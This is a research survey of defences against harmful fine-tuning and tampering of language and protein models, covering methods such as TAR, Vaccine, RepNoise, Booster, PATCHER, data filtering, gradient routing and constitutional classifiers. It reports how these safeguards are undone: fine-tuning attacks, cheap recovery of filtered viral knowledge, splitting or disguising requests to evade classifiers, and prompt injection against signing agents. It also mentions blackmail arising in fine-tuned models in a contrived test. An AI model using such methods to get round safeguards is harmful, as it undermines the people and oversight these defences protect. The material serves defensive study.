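These are large improvements over LLMU, but the training lowers general accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points before any attack. A developer can keep more capability by accepting less protection. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biology model kept a general accuracy of 62.5 percent, but its hazard score after attacks rose to 39.9 percent. The training also needed eight graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each.

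TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. For this task, L_TR rewards the attacked copy for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the original model. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Making a model bad at predicting biology text seems easier than making it keep refusing.

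The protection also depends on which attacks the developer simulates. Earlier versions of TAR failed against an attacker who trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, which brought the biology score to 58.7 percent. Once Tamirisa and colleagues included a short version of this attack in the inner loop, the score after the attack fell to 29.7 percent. They take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but a patch does not protect copies of the model that people have already downloaded. TAR was also less reliable against some adapters and learning rates outside the range used in training.

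After outside researchers tested TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found hazardous text in training data that was meant to be harmless. They also found a bug that had made their test attacks present data in the same orders used in training. The figures above come from the corrected version, in which the protection was consistent for 500 steps but by 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's data.

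When TAR withstands an attack, the model often loses its general knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, but note that it could also affect an honest user whose data includes some hazardous text. Ordinary fine-tuning still works. Training the biology-protected model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its hazard score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent.

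### Two aims and four kinds of loss

A defence can keep an attacked model from becoming harmful, or it can make the model less capable as it becomes harmful. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences into these two groups. Twelve aim for what the paper calls anchoring, which keeps the loss on the harmful task high so that the model does not learn the harmful behaviour. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, aim for self-destruction, which lets the model learn the behaviour but damages its general abilities. Despite their name, the "self-destructing models" of Henderson and colleagues belong with the anchoring methods, because their method, MLAC, blocks one task and tries to leave the rest of the model intact.

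Zloczower and colleagues also find that fourteen of the fifteen defences use one of four loss templates, and the other combines two. Each template starts from an alignment loss, L_align = L_s + L_c, where L_s is low if the model refuses harmful requests and L_c is low if it handles ordinary ones well. The templates differ in how they represent a future attacker, who tries to reduce L_h, the loss on harmful answers. This attacker is limited in every case, and in the group's own experiments longer training weakened most of the defences they tested.

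### A robust basin

One template looks for weights where refusals survive any small disturbance. If δ is a disturbance from some allowed set Δ, the loss is

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ).

The developer finds the disturbance that does the most damage, then trains the model to behave well despite it. This should put the weights in a basin, a region where the model stays safe, and a short fine-tuning run should not move them out of it.

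Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, disturb the signals between layers rather than the weights. They had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the signals a model produces for harmful requests, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. Each step of Vaccine runs the model twice. The first pass finds the gradient g_l of the refusal loss with respect to the signals in each layer l. The second pass adds the disturbance

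ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖g‖

to each layer, where ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together and ρ sets the total size of the disturbance. It then updates the weights to restore the refusals. In a model with just two layers, one signal each, gradients of 3 and 4, and ρ = 2, the disturbances would be 1.2 and 1.6.

Vaccine is meant for fine-tuning services, where harmful examples are a small part of a customer's data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They measured the model's accuracy on this task and the share of its answers to harmful instructions that a moderation model labeled unsafe. With 10 percent harmful examples, Vaccine reduced the unsafe share from 55.2 to 48.2 percent, and accuracy fell from 94.4 to 93.8 percent. With 20 percent harmful examples, the unsafe share was 56.6 percent with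 Vaccine and 60.0 percent with ordinary safety training.

These gains are small, and the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers 43.8 percent of the time even before the customer's fine-tuning. Stronger disturbances reduce unsafe answers more but also lower accuracy more. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 reduced the unsafe share from 54.4 to 44.2 percent and accuracy from 94.4 to 89.0 percent.

Vaccine takes about twice as long as ordinary safety training, 0.73 seconds per step instead of 0.37, but the provider runs it only once, however many customers it has. Huang and colleagues measured only about 0.1 GB of extra memory on top of 38.5 GB. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) nevertheless argues that storing gradients and disturbances for every layer takes a lot of memory, so it disturbs only selected layers.

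### Removing harmful information

Another template tries to remove whatever inside the model an attacker would build on. Its loss is

L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ).

Subtracting L_h pushes the model to predict harmful answers badly. R_purge penalises useful structure in the model's internal signals on harmful text.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues argue in *Representation Noising* (2024) that ordinary safety training leaves this structure in place and only bypasses it. Their method, RepNoise, pushes the signals towards random noise. Pure noise would carry no information about the text for later layers to use. RepNoise draws samples from both the signals and a normal distribution, measures how much the two sets differ, and trains each layer to reduce the difference.

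Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a successful defence. Harmful training should need more steps than the attacker can run, and the protection should cover harmful examples that the defender did not use. The model should keep its normal abilities, and harmless fine-tuning should work about as well as before.

They tested the first condition by attacking Llama-2-7b-chat with up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the model's answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. The table shows results for the largest attack at the highest learning rate.

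| Preparation | Harmfulness before attack | Harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Raising the harmful loss while preserving ordinary abilities | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The third preparation is RepNoise without the noise term, so nearly all of RepNoise's protection seems to come from that term. Vaccine also gave no protection in this test, which is far harsher than the one it was designed for.

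Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise does not reduce general capability. They claim protection only against harmful data of the same kind as the defender's, and in their experiments the defender's and attacker's data both came from the BeaverTails collection. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that methods like Vaccine also weaken as the share of harmful data rises. It suggests that defences added before release may share limits against attackers who adapt.

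### Looking ahead

MLAC and TAR belong to the look-ahead template, which simulates an attack and judges the result:

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ).

R penalises whatever the developer does not want to see in the attacked model θ′.

Simulating 64 steps for each update is expensive. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate only one. They had compared fine-tuning on film reviews with fine-tuning on harmful answers, and only the harmful answers made the harmful loss fall, including on harmful examples the model had not seen. Booster therefore penalises that fall directly. If f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful answers and w stands for the weights, it minimises

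f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)].

The bracketed term is how much the harmful loss drops after one simulated step of length α. For a small step, this is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖, so a gradient of length 3 and a step of 0.1 give a drop of about 0.3. Booster penalizes this drop, which favors weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. An attacker who starts from those weights makes slow progress at first, but the penalty does not directly control the slope farther away.

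Each update needs three passes through the model instead of one, to compute the refusal gradient, the harmful gradient, and the harmful gradient after the simulated step. Huang and colleagues report average harmful scores up to 17.26 percent lower than Vaccine's and 20.08 percent lower than RepNoise's, with similar accuracy on customers' tasks. The setting, as with Vaccine, is a provider's fine-tuning service. The defender has 5,000 harmful examples from the same source as the attacker's.

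CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but with the opposite aim. Booster wants the attacked model to have learned little, while CTRAP wants it to be useless. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, CTRAP trains the attacked model θ′ to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. R is then the loss on producing that token,

R(θ′) = −log p(error token | ordinary dialogue; θ′).

The released model θ still answers normally because L_align keeps it useful. The hope is that real harmful fine-tuning will push it in the same direction as the simulated step, towards a model that outputs only errors. This seems to depend on real attacks staying fairly close to that direction.

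### Coupling harmful learning to a loss of ability

The last template aims at the same kind of collapse without simulating an attack. It adds a term that ties harmful learning to a loss of ordinary ability:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ).

SEAM trains a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful tasks also makes it worse at ordinary ones. Let g_h be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c the gradient of the capability loss. A small attack step −ηg_h changes the capability loss by about −η(g_c · g_h). SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposing directions, which makes the dot product negative, so the attack step raises the capability loss. For example, if g_h = (1, 0), g_c = (−0.8, 0.6) and η = 0.1, the step reduces the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the capability loss by about 0.08. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and raises the harmful loss, so it combines self-destruction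 with some anchoring.

Unless the gradients are exactly opposite, some steps reduce both losses and so avoid the coupling. In this example, a step in the direction (−0.2, −0.6) would do so. SEAM should therefore work better against someone who trains only on harmful data than against someone who also trains the model to stay capable.

SDD creates the coupling through the training data. The developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so a question about making a weapon might get an answer about growing tomatoes. To get harmful answers, an attacker has to train this behavior away, and SDD is designed so that doing so also damages the model's general ability to follow instructions.

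For self-destruction methods, Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring capability throughout the attack. The attacker can stop at any point and keep the best version.

### Longer simulated attacks

As Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened TAR's simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, real attacks took longer to make progress. They concluded that a developer can make a model more robust by using more computing power, but the amount needed grows quickly if every update needs a new simulated attack.

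*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces this cost by reusing each attack. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ = θ_attacked − θ. This change is called the attack vector. PATCHER then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to refuse harmful requests both with and without the same δ added to its weights:

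αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ), with α = 0.5.

L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. After these 1,000 defence steps, PATCHER simulates a new attack on the improved model. It runs this cycle 15 times, for a total of 4,500 simulated attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. Simulating a new 300-step attack for every defence step would have taken 4.5 million attack steps.

The researchers compared the cost with that of other methods:

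| Method | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 h | 35 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.33 h | 36 GB |
| Booster | 3.32 h | 54 GB |
| TAR | 2.50 h | 71 GB |
| PATCHER | 2.25 h | 44 GB |
| PATCHER, attack and defence in parallel | 1.55 h | 91 GB |

The paper supports longer simulated attacks with a theorem. Let σ be the relative error in the gradient that the defender uses, compared with the exact gradient for the real attack. If the simulated attack has T_train steps and the real one has T_test, which is at least as many, then for a small learning rate η,

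σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + O(η²).

M₋ and M₊ measure how sharply the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. Longer simulated attacks make the bound smaller, and reusing an attack vector adds only a term in η². But the theorem assumes that the defender and attacker use the same data and learning rate. It also explains only part of the results, because PATCHER improved quickly as T_train rose from 50 to 300, even though this narrows the gap between the simulated attack and a 2,000-step attack only from 1,950 steps to 1,700.

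The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The attacker updated all its weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if another model, Qwen3-Max, gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score of 5. The table shows success rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and on HEx-PHI, a set from Qi and colleagues.

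| Source of the attacker's harmful data | AdvBench, ordinary safety training | AdvBench, PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary safety training | HEx-PHI, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% | 58.6% | 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 57.3% |

PATCHER had simulated its attacks with other examples from BeaverTails, so the first row is the easiest test. With Toxic-DPO, nearly all the benefit on AdvBench disappeared. A developer cannot know which data an attacker will choose, so the last row may be a better guide to how PATCHER would do after release.

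The size of the improvement also depends on the grader. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, PATCHER reduced attack success after the BeaverTails attack by about 30 percentage points when Qwen3-Max graded the answers, but by only 3 to 6 points when four other models graded the same experiment. All four still ranked PATCHER as the safest of the methods compared. A student labelled some of the AdvBench answers by hand and agreed with 42 of the 54 that Qwen3-Max had called harmful. This gives some support to the original grades, but it is still unclear how much of the 30-point gain is real.

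PATCHER reduced attack success on larger models, for example from 90.7 to 56.4 percent on AdvBench for Llama3-8B. It was less effective when the attacker had more data, and switching to a different optimization algorithm raised average attack success on the small model from about 21 to 44.9 percent. PATCHER may also make adapter training less effective for honest users. With PATCHER, fine-tuning all the weights on mathematics gave an accuracy of 29.6 percent, while adapters reached only 16.6 to 20.0 percent at the same learning rate. The researchers suggest that a model trained to resist limited changes to its weights may also respond less to the small changes that an adapter makes.

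## Leaving a capability out, or confining it to a part that can be deleted

The training methods above mostly start with a model that already has a dangerous ability and try to stop attackers from bringing it out. A developer can instead build a model that never learns the ability, or one that stores it in a small set of weights that can be deleted. An attacker would then have to teach the model the ability, which should take far more data and training than getting a model to stop refusing.

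### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Refusal training seems to leave a model's knowledge in place, as the ten-example attacks suggested. Unlearning methods train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, but they too seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with three small language models. They trained one on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-word probabilities in both languages until the two nearly matched. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started with random weights and copied the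 same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

Before the fine-tuning, all three models behaved almost identically, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from something that remained in its weights from the original training. Testing its answers would not have revealed it.

### Filtering the training text

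The most direct way to keep knowledge out of the weights is to remove it from the text the model learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword list checks every document. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the hazardous topics. About 92 percent of the training documents pass this stage and need no further check.
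2. A small text classifier reads each document that contains two or more keywords. It estimates whether the document really covers the hazardous topics or only uses some of the same words, and the filter removes documents that score above a threshold.

Because so few documents reach the classifier, running it took only 0.83 percent as much computation as training the language model.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first phase used 500 billion tokens of general web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialised material. The strong filter removed every document the keywords caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42 percent of documents in the first phase and 9.36 percent in the second. The weak filter also used only keywords in the first phase, but used both keywords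 and the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96 percent. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

A model can score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, and the researchers saw no decline in abilities unrelated to biology.

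They then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent of the amount of text used in the original training. Two of the four runs updated every weight and two used adapters. For comparison, they also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains adapters to scramble a model's internal signals on hazardous text. The filtered models resisted best in all but one of the tampering tests. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement over safeguards added after training at more than tenfold, since fine-tuning consistently undoes those safeguards within several hundred steps.

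Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous biology, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. For a well-meaning developer who might weaken a safeguard by accident, this may matter more than resistance to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much against a determined attacker, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run several thousand. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody knows how good the data has to be for an attack to work.

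Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it receives while it is running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well on this open-book test unless circuit breaking was added, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with open-book access. The researchers point out that someone who can find the relevant text may not need the model at all. That seems right when the person only needs to look up a fact, but less so when the model could read fifty papers and explain how they fit together.

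O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge by training the models on corrupted versions of the hazardous documents. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

Other groups have found that filtering works to varying degrees. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to a random-guessing baseline, while the model kept its useful abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens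 instead of whole documents. This removed more unwanted knowledge for the same loss of useful ability, and filtering became more effective as models grew.

### Filtered protein models

Developers of biological models rely on filtering more heavily. A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing letters much as a chat model learns to predict words. Most such models are open-weight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing the weights.

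Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well that justification holds. They trained models of a standard design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. They trained one version of each model on all the data and the others on data with some group of viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.

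The filters made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and did little damage elsewhere. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it about the same on others. Growing from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered model's viral score by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. Most of the viral drop was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. For influenza's family, the filter made almost no difference on this test.

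The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, until each performed as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took, in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The figures are ranges because the researchers tested each model only at intervals.

| Model size | To recover prediction of missing letters | To recover prediction of mutation effects |
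|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery in the table would cost $47 to $79 in rented processor time. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but at 650 million weights this loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral proteins. Even training on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, raised the largest filtered model's score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214.

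Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for less time than the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably have widened the gap that an attacker has to close. Their tests also measured skill at predicting viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. Still, their finding fits with a report by Scale, an AI data company, and several universities that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of Evo 2, a filtered genome model, and that common techniques can recover it.

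The protein result and *Deep Ignorance* involve similar amounts of computation, although they seem to contradict each other at first. The 305-million-token attack on the 6.9-billion-weight language model took about 13 exaFLOPs, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token. The largest protein model needed slightly more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this attack would cost about $50, and they treat its 10,000 steps as roughly enough to undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same 10,000 steps as evidence of resistance because they compare the filter with safeguards that fail after a few hundred.

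The two kinds of model do differ in the data an attacker needs. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases, already in the form a protein model needs. An attacker who wants to teach a chat model about weapons has to find, select and perhaps write the material. If data is the main obstacle, filtering should protect a language model better than a protein model even when both attacks take the same amount of computing. The protein study offers some support for this, since its models did not readily learn about one viral family from the others. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the data could help where filtering alone does not.

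### Steering knowledge into removable weights

Filtering depends on labels, which are poor at the scale of web text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering also produces a single model without the hazardous knowledge, while a developer may also want a version with that knowledge for vaccine researchers.

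Gradient routing lets the model train on everything but controls which weights learn from which text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask m on the signal a that leaves some part of the network. During training, they replace a with

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. Whatever m is, x equals a, so the model's prediction stays the same. On the way back, the gradient through this point is m times its usual size. If m is 1, the weights that produced a learn as usual, and if m is 0, they learn nothing through this route. Ordinary freezing protects the same weights all the time, whereas here the protection switches on and off with the text.

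To make a capability removable, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. Expand. Add spare neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route. Train the whole model from scratch. On chosen words in hazardous text, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the spare neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate. Delete the spare neurons, then train briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

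The first test used a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, and the unwanted subject was forests and trees. When every story on that subject was labeled, filtering withstood retraining best. When some were unlabeled, routing did better than filtering, although it made the model worse at other stories.

They attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the spare neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. This makes the prediction errors on those stories small, so the rest of the network learns little from them.

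In a larger model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology. After deletion, repair and retraining on two hazardous documents, the model's loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on text about hazardous biology, and 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. The gap between the two remained when they left the 20 routed items out of the calculation. But retraining on two documents is a very weak attack, and before the repair, the deletion had harmed the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on the biology text.

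Shilov and colleagues, working mainly at Anthropic, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject, in their main experiment one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. They then sort the training text into three groups and treat each differently:

| Text | While the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
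|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as harmless | Reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Everything else | All weights are active | All weights |

The second group trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues mask the updates to the weights, whereas the original method masks signals between layers. Their version blocks more of the hazardous text's influence and disturbs the rest of the model less.

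The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. After deleting the part meant to hold biology knowledge, they fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it matched a model trained on everything at predicting biology text. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data and with RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a trained model's internal signals on the unwanted subject.

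| Method | Steps until biology returned | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The attacker therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training had contained, so the model can have retained little of the knowledge. Part of the resistance may come from the model being slightly weaker overall, because masking slowed general learning by 5 to 6 percent. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, the later stages of relearning looked like those of the model trained with only biology articles removed.

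The method works well even when some labels are missing. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers tried to remove Spanish while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Less Spanish leaked through as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but that is a narrow range of very small models.

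In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a newer method on larger models. They add a separate module to each layer for every sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A provider can then switch modules on for trusted customers and off for everyone else. In their tests, one training run replaced five. With a module switched off, the model closely matched one trained on filtered data at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But they tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, compared with 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment. They expect a larger attack to recover some of it, as with filtering.

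Routing has to begin early in training to work this well. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the masking rule to an already trained mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The researchers added new experts for hazardous knowledge, trained with the mask, and then deleted them. The remaining model still scored 68.4 percent on WMDP questions. The mask keeps new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove the hazardous knowledge already there. The paper's own method therefore adds training to move existing knowledge into the experts that the developer will delete.

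### Copying the outputs into fresh weights

The Korean experiment also suggests a method for models that already exist. The student with random weights learned to behave like the English-only model without gaining a head start in learning Korean. A developer could therefore apply ordinary unlearning to a finished model and then train a new model with random weights to copy its outputs, a process called distillation. The new model should not acquire the knowledge that unlearning left hidden in the old one.

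Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods. In every case the student relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than the model it copied, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Copying helped less when the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62 percent accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and its student resisted relearning less.

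Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 and a noise value of 0.5 give a new weight of 0.83. The student then copies the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers at least 95 percent of its performance on the skills worth keeping, or until it has gone through the training data once. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes this repair longer.

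At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, because the student can copy outputs on unlabelled text. These results come from small models built for the experiment. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but general accuracy fell by 4.88 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning beforehand would add little cost for them.

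### Which harms depend on missing knowledge

These methods all work best when causing harm requires specific facts that appear in a small part of the training text. For example, someone who writes fluently and reasons well still cannot make a pathogen more transmissible without knowing the biology.

These methods do much less to prevent harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered toxic and harmful text from training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one set of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from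 almost any text.

Work on Google's Gemini models suggests the same. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours that arise in fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Another model, the teacher, wrote the answers in the fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the behaviours, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the remaining data transmit the behaviours.

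Gradient routing may be more useful here, because it can separate behaviours as well as facts. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent on a five-by-five grid to reach two kinds of square, one wanted and one unwanted. They trained a different part of the network on each kind, then used only the part for the wanted square. This worked even when, in all but a small share of runs, the researchers could not see which kind of square the agent had reached. However, a grid with two goals is much simpler than a chat model, and the approach works only if the agent still acts sensibly with just one part in use.

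Many harmful uses draw on skills that the developer wants to keep. A model needs the same skills to write a fraudulent business letter as a genuine one, and much of what it takes to repair insecure software also helps to attack it. Even in biology the boundary is unclear, because general textbooks contain much of what a weapon-maker would need. Cloud and colleagues warn that a filter may therefore have to remove so much that the model becomes useless for biology, and that deleting one capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. Rathi and Radford note that their own filter selects text by subject, so it also removes related knowledge that doesn't contribute to the dangerous capability.

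## Keeping the safety component where the optimizer cannot reach it

The defences described so far all place the safeguard inside a model that someone else may train. A developer can also put it in a separate component that the optimizer cannot write to, such as a filter on another machine. If a customer fine-tunes a chat model and a second model checks its answers, the second model's weights stay the same however long the training runs.

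A safety component may lose its effect even if nobody can change it. The system must also be unable to run without the component, or an attacker can bypass it. Whether this requirement can be met depends mostly on who controls the machine.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) tested separation on AI agents that sign documents with a cryptographic key. Attackers planted instructions in the material that the agents read. Against three models that tended to follow such instructions, between 14.6 and 22.9 percent of attacks succeeded. When fixed checks outside the model had to approve each signature, no attacks succeeded. Without these checks, attacks on one of the models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on one hosting service and 14.6 percent on another, although both used the same model name. However, the protection is unreliable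 if the operator cannot name the right document in advance. A fixed rule is also much easier to write for approving a signature than for judging whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous.

### Filters on the provider's machines

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can pass every request and answer through a filter that customers cannot switch off. Anthropic guards Claude models this way against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used two classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. The request classifier was there partly to catch attempts to get around the answer classifier. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a written list of what is and isn't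 allowed.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also added 23.7 percent to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Such attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one attack and to 32.3 percent under another. But the drop varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduce its capability less.

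The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. This worked better but cost 50 percent more. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only the most suspicious tenth of traffic.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's own activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If a is the list of activations for one token, the probe computes

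probability of harm = sigmoid(W·a + b),

where training sets the weights W and the number b. To avoid false alarms from a single odd word, the system averages the scores over recent tokens. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe is almost free. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion weights would take about eight billion.

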